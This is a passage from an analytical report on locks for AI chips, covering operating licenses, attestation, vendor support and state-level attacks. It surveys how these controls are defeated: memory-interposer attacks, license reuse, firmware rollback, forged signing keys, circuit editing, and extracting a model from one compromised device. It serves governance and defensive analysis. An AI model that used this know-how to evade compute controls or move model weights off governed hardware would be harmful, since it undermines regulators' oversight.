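A more immediate problem is that the test takes about 2.9 seconds, nearly 300 times as long as the 10-millisecond exchange described above. An owner who ran it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of fiber. The paper acknowledges that owners might speed up the test by overclocking the chip or improving the code. For now, fingerprints would be more useful for confirming which chip is in front of an inspector than for measuring how far away a chip is.

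Tee and Happel worry that owners could attack their own chips with ion beams and laser microscopes, and they cite laboratory attacks that used this equipment on other kinds of chip. They do not report anyone extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU this way.

### The 2025 attacks on confidential computing

Intel and AMD make the main processors in most AI servers. Like NVIDIA, they don't promise that their confidential computing products will withstand sophisticated physical attacks. In the fall of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that fall under this exclusion, each using a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory modules.

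| Attack | Access | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Brief physical access to a server with DDR4 memory, and control of its software | About $50 | Read and changed protected data on Intel processors, and defeated attestation on AMD's |
| WireTap | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory, and control of its software | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel processor's attestation key |
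| TEE.fail | Physical access to a server with newer DDR5 memory, and control of its software | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys on current Intel servers and undermined attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing |

Researchers at KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and Durham University developed Battering RAM. A group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and, with a company called Synkhronix, TEE.fail. WireTap and TEE.fail exploited how these processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time. By recording the encrypted traffic and looking for repetitions, the researchers could work out secrets without breaking the encryption.

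All three attacks require time alone with the server and control of its software, which the owner has and an outsider usually lacks.

The price of the equipment would not deter an owner either. Eight H100s at $30,000 each cost $240,000, so even $1,000 of equipment adds less than half a percent to the cost of one server, and the owner can reuse it on others. A stolen attestation key is worse than a reusable tool because the owner can use it to sign false statements about any number of machines until the manufacturer finds out and revokes it. This makes the attack closer to a class break than its physical method suggests.

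The attacks worked only on the server's main processor, whose memory modules plug into the circuit board. An H100's memory is inside the same package as the GPU, where there is no socket for such a device. TEE.fail undermined NVIDIA's system by forging statements about the main processor that the GPU works with, which did not require extracting the GPU's device key. A ping that relies only on that key would therefore withstand these attacks. A scheme to verify what a server is computing would be much more vulnerable, because it usually has to trust the main processor as well.

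### Whether anyone had asked for stronger protection

Supporters of HEMs can reply that these products are weak against attacks by their owners because hardly any customers wanted to pay for more protection. Most buyers of confidential computing are companies that rent servers from large cloud providers. They worry about hackers and curious administrators, and few expect Microsoft or Google to wire a recording device into a server.

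Intel's history supports this. The first version of its SGX system checked that nobody had altered protected memory or replaced it with an old copy, but it could cover only a small amount of memory. Intel dropped that check for servers because customers preferred being able to protect hundreds of gigabytes.

Consumer DRM provides better evidence for the same point. Microsoft expected Xbox One owners to attack their own consoles, so it designed the console's security on the assumption that even working memory could be tampered with. A $500 product thus addressed in 2013 a danger that the threat models for much more expensive servers still excluded in 2025. The two companies had different customers in mind.

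That makes better protection for AI chips plausible but doesn't show how well it would work. An accelerator moves far more data than a console, so checking all of it would slow the chip more and use more power. An attack on the Xbox One's power supply also eventually broke its security, and memory encryption would not have prevented that. Demand, including from governments, can only influence chips that engineers have yet to design, so the millions of accelerators already in data centers will keep their present protection for as long as they run.

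## Licenses that expire and must be renewed

The owner of an unlocked game console can usually keep using it that way for as long as it works. An operating license that expires lets the regulator reconsider permission long after the sale. Suppose investigators discover a smuggled AI chip a year after it starts running. At the rate of aging assumed earlier, about two-thirds of the chip's value would remain, and the regulator could deny that value to the new owner by refusing further licenses. But the refusal would have no effect on a chip that no longer checks for licenses.

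### Petrie's firmware license

James Petrie's 2024 design, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, is a deliberately simple version. Each license is a small file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity of the chip it is for, and a license number. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, and the manufacturer's signature on the firmware prevents an owner from substituting another key. The chip uses the license as follows:

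1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a license.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, has a higher number than any license it has used before, allows a sensible number of cycles, and carries the regulator's signature.
3. If no license passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If a license passes, the chip permanently records its number, adds the allowance to a meter, and works normally.
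5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, would use them up in about 6.8 days. Halving the clock speed would make the license last almost two weeks, but the chip would do roughly the same total amount of work.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time. The firmware doesn't have to recognize what the chip is computing, so Petrie expects it to be simpler than NVIDIA's mining limiter. He roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months to build and a sturdier version would take six.

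### Slowing a chip and charging for extras

Petrie's design turns the whole chip on or off. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND study from the same year, Kulp and Gonzales considered finer control. Ansari reports that they suggested adding logic to keep the readings of the H100's existing counters below maximums set by a license.

An unlicensed chip could also slow down instead of stopping. At 1% of normal performance, 10,000 unlicensed chips could do about as much arithmetic as 100 licensed ones. That would be too little to train a leading model but might be enough for fine-tuning. An honest owner can diagnose a slow chip more easily than a dead one, but for a cloud company with customers waiting, the slowdown would be almost as disruptive as a shutdown.

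Intel On Demand is a commercial product similar to these schemes. Intel offered both a one-time license that activated a feature and a metered license that charged for use. The features included circuits on its Xeon server processors that speed up encryption, data compression and database work. Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* shows that customers installed activation keys for particular processors, and that the system identified each processor by a protected number. Intel's technical documentation also describes attestation of the processor's license state and meter readings.

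The one-time license is closer to a console unlock than to Petrie's license, because the buyer never has to renew it. The metered form is a better precedent for measuring use. In both forms, customers were buying extra functions, so a failed license did not put the processor's basic operation at risk.

Intel appears to have abandoned the program. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack it, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* points out that its software support and documentation have disappeared. TechSpot says the program ended because it was unpopular. This is evidence that customers dislike paying to unlock hardware they have already bought, but not that the locks were weak.

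### Ways around a license

Most attacks on Petrie's scheme try to obtain more running time than the regulator meant to allow. Petrie proposes a defense for each:

| Failure | What the owner gains | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| License reuse | Unlimited running time from one file | A record of used license numbers that the owner cannot rewrite |
| Firmware rollback | A chip running old firmware without the license check | A rollback counter, with attestation that the owner has raised it |
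| Stockpiling | Running time after the regulator stops issuing licenses | Proof that the chip has used its earlier licenses |
| Copied device identity | One license for many chips | A unique identity that the owner cannot change |
| Meter tampering | Cycles that the chip does not count | Several meters, with loss of the remaining allowance if they disagree |
| Stolen signing key | Any number of valid licenses | Secure storage and joint signing |

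It is hard to stop an owner from reusing a license. If the chip records used licenses in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory, use a license, and then restore the copy. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the old record also has a valid signature. Fuses are safer because the chip can burn them and nobody can easily restore them, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits.

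At 6.8 days per license, five years of continuous use would take about 270 licenses. If each license used up one fuse and the chip had 100 to spare, each license would have to last 18 days. With 30 fuses, it would have to last two months. Switching the chip off also discards the rest of the current license, so frequent restarts would use up the fuses faster. A shortage of secure memory therefore requires longer licenses, which means the regulator must wait longer for a refusal to take effect.

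Alternatively, the chip could generate a new random number each time it starts and request a license for that number, as in Petrie's later off-switches. The chip would then need no permanent record, and an owner couldn't collect licenses in advance because the chip would not yet have generated the numbers. But the chip couldn't restart until the regulator replied.

Petrie's licenses have no expiration date and run out only through use, so owners can stockpile them. A license file saved today will still work in three years. An owner with 14 unused licenses per chip could keep running the chips for 95 days after the regulator stopped issuing licenses, long enough to finish a three-month training run. The regulator can shorten this period by issuing a few licenses at a time and requiring attestation that the chips have used them.

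A smuggler might not need to attack the chip, because a front company could apply for licenses while pretending to have the chips and then forward the license files to the real owner. Petrie proposes to stop issuing licenses if inspectors find chips missing. Renewal makes inspections more useful, but the regulator still has to discover the deception.

### When the license check is gone

All these defenses require the chip to run the license check and act on the result. An owner who finds a flaw that lets altered firmware run, or who disables the circuit that halts the chip, never needs another license. Against such an attack, a renewable license is no better than a one-time lock, because the chip keeps working even if the regulator refuses to renew.

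Some attacks supply false permission, while others remove the need for permission. The defender can often respond to false permission by rejecting an application, replacing a key or demanding better proof of identity. These responses would not work against a chip that can run without a license, and neither would making new firmware a condition of the next license.

Renewal can still help a little after such an attack, because the regulator has a reason to investigate if an owner's chips stop requesting licenses. To avoid suspicion, the owner could keep requesting licenses for unlocked chips, although producing believable evidence of use would take extra work. An owner in openly hostile territory could stop requesting licenses altogether.

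Petrie lists disabling the halt and avoiding the usage checks among the possible attacks, and says the defenses depend on how engineers build the chip. His later *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims to make license checks much harder to remove by distributing thousands of them across the hardware. In the firmware version, one software flaw could be enough to defeat the checks.

### NVIDIA's virtual GPU licenses

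NVIDIA already sells renewable licenses for software that divides a GPU among several virtual machines, or simulated computers. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine starts at full capability and tries to borrow a license from a server. If it has no license after 20 minutes, the software limits graphics to 15 frames a second and slows computing work. After 24 hours, the limit drops to three frames a second, and programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing, stop working.

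The server can be in NVIDIA's cloud or in the customer's data center. NVIDIA's *Delegated License Service User Guide* explains that a server in the customer's data center has no connection to NVIDIA's licensing portal, so an administrator downloads the licenses and transfers them by hand. Since version 3.4 of the server software, the file containing them has been valid for three years from download. Virtual machines can therefore hold short leases from the server even if the customer contacts NVIDIA very rarely.

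Unofficial substitutes for NVIDIA's license server defeated the scheme. One of them, *FastAPI-DLS*, worked with NVIDIA's software through the 17.x releases, but works with 18.x and 19.x only if the client is also altered. NVIDIA began requiring newer server software with version 18, which suggests that it had tightened the license check. That would be a partial success for NVIDIA, since a substitute server was no longer enough. Attackers then began altering the program that performed the check.

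This is good evidence that frequent renewal can't protect a weak license check, but weaker evidence about Petrie's design. The virtual GPU client is ordinary software on a machine the customer controls, whereas secure boot is supposed to reject altered chip firmware. The existence of a substitute also doesn't show how many customers used it.

NVIDIA relies heavily on contracts. For some uses its software doesn't check for a license, and for one type of virtual GPU that several people can share, it checks only one user's license. A business that wants support and future sales has reasons to pay anyway. A smuggler has already broken the law to get the chip, so a license agreement is unlikely to restrain them much.

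### The 2022 theft from NVIDIA

In February 2022 the extortion group LAPSUS$ broke into NVIDIA's systems. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022) reports that NVIDIA confirmed the theft of employee passwords and proprietary information. The group claimed to have taken a terabyte of data, but NVIDIA did not confirm this. The files it released included two certificates that let their holder sign software as NVIDIA.

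Both leaked NVIDIA certificates had expired, but Windows could still load malware signed with them. Windows usually rejects software signed with expired certificates but treats certificates issued before July 29, 2015, more leniently, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. Researchers found malware carrying NVIDIA's signature within days of the leak. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* concluded that the expiration dates did little to reduce the danger.

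The thieves used stolen credentials to produce genuine signatures, so they did not need to break the mathematics behind them. Windows still accepted the expired certificates. Petrie's licenses would be even more exposed because they contain no date, and a thief with the regulator's private key could keep making new ones until the manufacturer replaced the public key in the chips.

Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* found that attackers later used the leaked certificate to sign a version of a malicious driver. It also explains that Microsoft revokes a certificate only after someone notices and reports the misuse. LAPSUS$ made the misuse easier to detect by publishing what it stole. A government that stole a license-signing key would have good reason to keep the theft secret and forge licenses only for its own chips.

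The theft shows that a leading chipmaker can lose signing credentials, and strong hardware does not reduce that risk. It is not an example of someone unlocking AI chips, because the stolen certificates identified Windows software and did not authorize firmware inside a GPU.

### Keeping the keys safe

Petrie's firmware scheme relies on keeping two signing keys secret. A thief could use the regulator's key to issue unlimited licenses, or the manufacturer's key to sign firmware that needs no license, which the chip will accept as genuine. The second theft is worse because the altered firmware no longer checks for a license, so replacing the regulator's key will not help. A dishonest employee at the manufacturer could achieve the same result without stealing a key, by adding a back door before the company signs the firmware.

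*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends protecting the license-signing keys with hardware security modules and strict physical access controls, and using different keys for different batches of chips. If each of ten equal batches had its own key, a thief who stole one key could license only a tenth of the chips. This advantage disappears if the thief can take all ten keys from the same room.

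Losing the license-signing key is dangerous too. If somebody destroyed every copy, honest owners' chips would stop once they had used up their remaining licenses. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. With the firmware design, the manufacturer could also replace the public key through an update. His distributed hardware version wires the public key into the chip's circuits, where an update can't change it, so the backups are essential.

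### Outages and isolated sites

A license system can fail without being attacked. In NVIDIA's virtual GPU service, a virtual machine that shuts down improperly may not return its license. NVIDIA warns in *Virtual GPU Software v19.0 through 19.3* (2025) that the license can remain unavailable to other machines for seven days, and that a customer who frequently creates and discards virtual machines may run out of licenses. NVIDIA lets customers group up to nine license servers so that if one fails, another can take over.

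An AI chip could carry spare licenses to get through an outage. In Petrie's example, one unused license would keep the chip running for almost another week, but it would also let an owner continue for almost a week after the regulator decided to stop them. Ten spares would protect against a two-month outage and delay a deliberate shutdown by as long.

Licenses can be renewed at sites without an internet connection. Staff can carry license files on a storage device into an air-gapped data center, one physically disconnected from outside networks. In the firmware design, the owner can request the files by emailing a list of chip identities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes delivering licenses on physical media.

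Sending information out of such a site is more sensitive. Petrie estimates that his distributed hardware version must output about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to request a license. If that is the amount per chip, 10,000 chips would send out 100 megabytes with each renewal. Encrypted secrets look like random numbers, so a security officer would struggle to confirm that nothing else was leaving the building. The basic firmware license avoids this problem but gives the regulator less protection against stockpiling unless the chips send back proof of use.

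### Coercion and joint signing

Whoever can refuse a license can stop the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats this as the purpose of the system, a "controllable pause button" that would let governments or an international body halt large AI projects. O'Gara and colleagues think licensing could also make countries more willing to cooperate by giving each more confidence that the others were following the rules. But a country whose hospitals or armed forces depended on the chips would have to worry that whoever issues the licenses might withhold them in an unrelated dispute.

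Choosing a different signer only partly solves this. CNAS would allow either the manufacturer or a regulator to issue renewals. Petrie thinks the manufacturer has a conflict of interest and should probably not decide who gets a license, but could distribute licenses a regulator has approved. A regulator has less commercial interest in approving customers but may have more political reasons to refuse them.

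Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each license, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. The effect on theft and loss depends on the number of signatures. For illustration, suppose that each key has a 5% chance of theft and a separate 5% chance of permanent loss during a chip's working life, and that what happens to one key does not affect the others:

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that too few keys survive |
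|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.0001% | 0.06% |

Requiring two signatures out of three reduces the risks of both theft and loss. Requiring all three makes theft very unlikely, but losing any one key would then cause a shutdown. The actual improvement would be smaller if the keyholders shared a weakness. For example, if all nine used the same model of security module, one flaw could expose every key.

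Joint signing helps less with coercion, because keyholders coerce by refusing to sign. In the six-of-nine arrangement, any four keyholders can block a license. A country that feared a politically motivated shutdown would want a low threshold, so that a few friendly keyholders could keep its chips running, while one that feared secret approval of a rival's project would want a high threshold. Negotiators could choose a compromise, but no threshold would remove both fears.

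The same parties would also have to control the firmware. In Petrie's basic design, the manufacturer signs the firmware that contains the regulators' public keys and the license check. Even if nine governments had to agree on every license, a manufacturer acting alone, or under pressure from its own government, could sign new firmware that accepted different keys or skipped the license check. Firmware releases would therefore need joint signing too, so an urgent security fix would have to wait until enough signers approved it.

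## Drivers, updates and vendor support as leverage

Someone who has unlocked a game console can play pirated games on it without further help from its maker. The operators of an AI cluster depend on their chipmaker for much longer. They use its firmware, drivers and libraries every day, and they want bug fixes, spare parts and sometimes help from its engineers. A chipmaker could therefore punish an owner who broke a lock by withholding further support. This would make the chips slower, less reliable and more expensive to run, but it would not switch them off.

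### Which layers only the vendor can supply

The software for an AI chip comes in layers, each of which relies on those below it, and the lowest is signed firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's kernel driver (the program that connects the operating system to the chip) sends the chip several firmware files during startup. Secure boot prevents anyone without NVIDIA's private key from replacing these files, unless they find a flaw in its check.

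Outsiders can do more with the higher layers. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, so other programmers can change it. One startup did so to restore direct communication between consumer graphics cards. A modified driver still has to supply the chip with NVIDIA's signed firmware. Above the driver are the closed parts of CUDA, then compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines.

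AI developers already combine software from different suppliers. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined the code that the Chinese company Tencent used to train a large model on NVIDIA's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules. The code used an NVIDIA library to move data between chips and a Microsoft library to divide the model among them. The NVIDIA library works only with NVIDIA's chips.

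| Layer | Who can supply it | If NVIDIA stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Only NVIDIA | Saved copies still run, but nobody can fix them |
| Kernel driver | NVIDIA, or others who modify its published code | Others can maintain it, using old firmware |
| CUDA and compilers | Mainly NVIDIA, though others can write substitutes | Saved copies still run, and replacing them takes a lot of work |
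| Libraries | NVIDIA, other companies and AI developers | Developers can write their own, which may be slower at first |
| Repairs and parts | NVIDIA, its partners and independent shops | The owner loses the warranty and pays for repairs |

NVIDIA would also find it hard to keep new software from a particular owner. A firmware signature doesn't specify who may use the firmware. Firmware released for lawful customers will also run on a smuggled chip of the same model, and the smuggler's customer needs only one person to pass it on. To prevent this, NVIDIA would have to tie each copy to a particular chip, as Petrie does with his licenses.

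### Forcing owners to update

A console owner who wants to keep a flaw in the current firmware can decline the next update and stay offline. CNAS has proposed a security module that would deny owners of governed AI chips this choice by blocking a chip from operating unless its firmware and software were up to date.

The difficulty is that a chip cannot tell by itself that newer firmware exists. A rollback counter stops the owner from returning to an older version but does not make them install a newer one, and an owner who controls the network can block any message announcing an update. An operating license gets around this because the owner has to let it in. A system that combined the two could work as follows:

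1. The manufacturer fixes the flaw and signs the new firmware as, say, version 8.
2. The regulator issues new licenses that work only with version 8 or later.
3. A chip that still runs version 7 stops when its current license runs out.
4. Once the owner installs version 8, the rollback counter goes up and the chip rejects version 7.

If the manufacturer took 30 days to write the fix, owners had another 30 days to test it, and licenses lasted a week, the flaw would remain usable for up to 67 days after its discovery. Stockpiled licenses would extend this period. The regulator could shorten the testing period, but operators dislike changing firmware during a long training run, and a faulty compulsory update could stop thousands of honest owners' chips at once. Some owners could also disable the module within the 67 days, and they would then never need the update.

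Today's chips are much less strict about software versions. Gu and colleagues ran two generations of NVIDIA's driver, each with its own version of CUDA, on the same H100 server, and both worked. So an owner who wants to keep using older software generally can.

### NVIDIA's policy on diverted chips

NVIDIA says it does not help people who use its chips in violation of export controls. After prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants, the company called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" and said it provided no service or support for diverted systems, according to Wccftech's *SuperMicro Allegedly Smuggled $2.5B in NVIDIA Chips to China With Fake Servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* reports that NVIDIA repeated the policy in a later smuggling case and added that diverted products would get no updates. In June 2026,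 Jensen Huang told shareholders that building data centers from smuggled products was a dead end. The Next Web (2026) quotes him as saying that data centers need "trusted hardware, software, networking, and continuing support."

None of these statements includes a figure for the cost of going without support, but it could be large. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips, their firmware and the network interact, and NVIDIA's engineers can read source code that the owner cannot. If 10,000 chips cost $300 million and last five years, each day of use costs about $164,000. An owner who lost 10% of that time to faults that NVIDIA could have fixed would waste about $6 million a year.

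Missing updates would add to the loss. NVIDIA releases new versions of CUDA every few months, and software improvements can make a chip faster long after its sale. If they added 15% a year, a chip that went three years without updates would have only 66% of the performance of an identical, supported chip. The unsupported chip would not slow down, but it would fall behind supported ones. That matters a great deal to a company competing with supported rivals, and less to a government with one particular project.

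NVIDIA has a commercial reason to emphasize these costs, since lawmakers would have less reason to require tracking if they believed smuggled chips were useless. Buyers evidently do not believe the chips are useless. A June 2026 letter to NVIDIA published by the Senate Banking Committee lists criminal cases alleging the diversion of $510 million in servers and the export or attempted export of $160 million in H100 and H200 chips. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the same committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

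Withholding support also requires knowing whom to refuse. NVIDIA can act quickly against a named customer. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that NVIDIA put Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, on its block list in June 2025, a month after federal investigators asked for its sales records and without a formal order to stop. This ended sales and shipments to Megaspeed but did not affect the chips it already had. According to the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed.

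### Repairs without NVIDIA

A broken chip is a more immediate problem than missing updates. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, describes about a dozen small companies in China that repair NVIDIA's AI chips, which is legal there. One had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was handling up to 500 AI chips a month and testing them in a room that could hold 256 servers. Another company could repair up to 200 a month.

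The first company charged $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and the second charged about 10% of the original price. People in the industry told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which implies that 20% to 50% fail each year. At the first company's prices, repairs for 10,000 GPUs would cost $2.8 million to $14 million a year, or about 1% to 5% of what the chips cost. NVIDIA would have replaced most defective chips under warranty, which usually lasts three years, so an owner without vendor support pays more for repairs but can still afford them.

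It is harder to judge whether the shops can handle enough chips. If China has 450,000 smuggled chips, as Tavenner estimates, and they fail as often as Reuters' sources suggest, owners will eventually need 90,000 to 225,000 repairs a year. A dozen companies as large as the first could do 72,000. But the operator in the study that Avellar and Grunewald cite replaced only about 0.45% of its GPUs a year. At that rate, about 2,000 of the 450,000 chips would fail each year, and the first company could repair them all. Smuggled chips that run around the clock with poor maintenance probably fail more often than that operator's did, but perhaps not a hundred times as often, which is roughly what 225,000 repairs a year would imply.

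The repairs include replacing fans, fixing circuit boards and diagnosing memory faults. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), based on visits to Chinese repair shops, describes technicians who salvage valuable components from dead boards. They can keep a fleet running by using some of its chips for parts, but they cannot sign new firmware, and they could not restore a device key that a tamper response had erased. Independent repairs would also complicate inspections of governed AI chips, because an owner could blame a repair shop for marks that an inspector took as evidence of tampering.

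The buyers in the Reuters story knew that NVIDIA would not honor a warranty, but they were not discouraged. Traders said demand was moving to the newer B200, at more than 3 million yuan (about $418,000) for an eight-chip server.

### Moving to Chinese chips and software

Repair shops and saved software help owners keep using NVIDIA's chips without NVIDIA's help. The company would also lose leverage over owners who could move their work to another maker's chips. This would be easier with software designed from the start for several kinds of chip, or with translation layers, which let programs written for CUDA run on other hardware. Huawei is investing in translation layers.

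By late 2026, Chinese developers had moved well beyond experimenting with domestic chips. *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026) relays a report by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that China Telecom had trained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and used Huawei's MindSpore software at every stage from initial training to inference. By Rahman's figures, the cluster could do about as much arithmetic as 5,000 H100s. The delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and ByteDance completed the initial training of a model on domestic chips. In June, Shen (2026) had already counted five models trained on Chinese chips in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*.

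Chinese software is also becoming less dependent on any one chipmaker. FlagOS, a system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supports 35 chips from 21 manufacturers. When the AI company SenseTime released a small model in November, more than 10 Chinese chipmakers had it running the same day, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026). Adapting a finished model to a chip is much easier than training a large one, but until recently each chipmaker had to do this adaptation slowly and largely on its own.

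On December 1, DeepSeek released the code it uses on Ascend chips to run one of its models for customers. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, reports that the same program also supports recent NVIDIA GPUs. So even on NVIDIA's chips, DeepSeek maintains its own software for some of the work that NVIDIA's libraries would otherwise do, though it still relies on NVIDIA's firmware.

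DeepSeek's measurements show how much performance a developer can lose by switching. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) gives its comparison with a rival product that DeepSeek did not name:

| Measure, per card | Ascend | Rival | Ascend as a share of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of processing the user's input | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Speed of generating the answer | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
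| Off-peak revenue per hour | 118 yuan | 318 yuan | 37% |

Chu writes in Global Times that the Ascend version's cost-efficiency is first-tier. For that to be true, buying and running an Ascend card would have to cost little more than a third of what the rival costs. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in November that Huawei's technology was about two years behind.

Training is harder to move off NVIDIA chips. ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported in August that many Chinese companies still used NVIDIA for their most sophisticated models. One researcher estimated that moving an established operation to Ascend could add at least 50% to a project's time and cost. DeepSeek had earlier delayed a model because of persistent problems training it on Chinese chips. The Heritage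 Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* attributes those problems to unstable hardware, slow connections and inferior software.

These penalties are substantial, but much of the burden of moving comes only once. The founder of MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, said in December that a shortage of computing power had been the biggest constraint on its latest model. If other developers are in the same position, they value an additional NVIDIA chip mainly for its computing power and would want it with or without support.

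### Generators and utilities

In *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, published by Just Security in September 2025, Janet Egan, a senior fellow at CNAS, disputes the argument by some American officials and companies that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology. She compares chips to generators. Once a generator is running, its manufacturer does not control what it powers, and the owner can replace it with another brand. An electric utility has lasting control because it can change the price or cut off the supply.

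Egan accepts that CUDA makes switching expensive but argues that developers can do it anyway. She points out that Anthropic moved most of its work from NVIDIA's GPUs to chips from Amazon and Google, and that Google DeepMind now trains its models on Google's own chips. Both companies could get many very good alternative chips, with help from the people who designed them. Chinese developers have fewer and slower chips, so their move was likely to take longer. The models they trained on domestic chips in 2026 nevertheless support her prediction.

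Her comparison also explains why the same dependence can look strong or weak. Losing NVIDIA's support is like losing the maintenance contract for a generator, which raises the owner's costs and shortens the machine's life. If a chip with software three years out of date does two-thirds of the work it could do with current software, 10,000 unsupported chips do as much as about 6,700 supported ones. That is a serious loss for a cloud company, but the fleet could still complete a large training run.

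If the chips needed an operating license, refusing to renew it would take all 10,000 out of use, provided the license check still worked. The CNAS security module would allow the same control through software updates. Egan proposes renting computing power to Chinese customers through the cloud, which would give this control without changing the chip. The chips would stay in the provider's own building, so it could cut off a customer without having to defeat tampering.

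Chinese officials also understand the difference between owning equipment and depending on a supplier to keep it running. Washington approved sales of advanced chips to some Chinese companies, but Beijing had not let its AI companies buy them, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). A chip that stopped whenever a foreign regulator withheld a license would give Beijing a stronger reason to refuse.

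## State adversaries with laboratories and chip factories

A government that dislikes foreign control over its chips can refuse to buy them, obtain them and try to remove the controls, or make its own. The people who attacked game consoles were mostly hobbyists and pirates with small budgets, and those who sold hacking tools risked prosecution. A state may have laboratories for taking chips apart, intelligence services and chip factories (fabs). Laws against breaking digital locks do not restrain it on its own territory.

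Freedom from those laws mainly changes how an attacker can organize. A pirate group has to hide its staff and customers, but a government can openly hire hundreds of engineers, order domestic companies to help them, and give a working method to every data center in the country.

If an intelligence service steals the design of an AI chip, its laboratories can much more easily find the few transistors that enforce a license among the billions on the chip. Petrie notes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that a government might also know of an unpublished weakness in a signature algorithm. It could then forge licenses without opening a chip. He proposes mixing several types of security block on each chip, partly to defend against this.

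Defenders can also use their intelligence services to look for secret AI projects. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect governments to watch rivals' AI researchers for suspicious changes in behavior and to search satellite images for unexplained new buildings. This surveillance could expose a large unlocking program even if the chips themselves reported nothing.

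### Taking chips apart

Chipmakers run failure-analysis laboratories to find out why their products break, and an attacker can use the same equipment on someone else's chip. Imaging, which usually destroys the chip, means photographing its layers one at a time to work out its circuits and any program built into them. Probing measures signals inside a running chip and may reveal a secret key while the chip is using it. Circuit editing uses a focused ion beam to cut or add tiny connections, perhaps so that a license check always passes.

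Ansari accepts that states can do all of this but argues that it does not scale to thousands of chips. The strength of that argument depends on how many edits each chip needs. Suppose a state has 100 editing machines that run continuously, preparing a chip takes a day of machine time, and each edit takes ten minutes and always succeeds. If a single edit disabled the lock, the machines could unlock 10,000 chips in just over 100 days. If each chip had 10,000 security blocks, as Petrie proposes, and the attacker had to edit half of them, the same job would take almost ten years, by which time the chips would be obsolete.

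Petrie also points out that AI chips made with processes finer than 7 nanometers have features smaller than the most common ion-beam tools can resolve. That should stop an attacker with ordinary equipment, but it is weaker protection against a state, because less common tools that use lighter ions can make finer cuts, and chip companies themselves edit advanced prototypes to test corrections. "7 nanometers" is also the name of a manufacturing generation rather than a measurement, and the closest wires on such a chip are tens of nanometers apart.

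### Learning from a few chips

A laboratory does not need to edit 10,000 chips if it can learn from a few how to unlock the rest with software. It could sacrifice some chips to photograph their permanent boot program, and programmers could then search that program for a mistake, perhaps with help from AI systems. An exploit they found would be a class break, meaning it would work on every chip with the same flaw, and the manufacturer could not patch it. Andrew Huang similarly attacked the first Xbox by working on his own console, and other consoles of that version contained the same secret program.

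A state that ruined 1,000 chips in the laboratory, at $30,000 each, would lose only $30 million, or 1% of the value of a 100,000-chip fleet. Designers can limit what the laboratory finds by giving each chip different secrets, so that reading one does not unlock another, or by keeping secrets out of the main security block, as Petrie does. Neither measure helps if the license check itself contains a mistake.

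Governed chips could also keep a powerful AI model from leaving approved hardware. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might have to compromise only one device to extract such a model, which could then run on any capable chip. Film studios faced the same weakness in protecting their content. A laboratory that is far too slow to unlock a fleet of chips may still be able to extract a model from one of them.

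### Changing the chip before it ships

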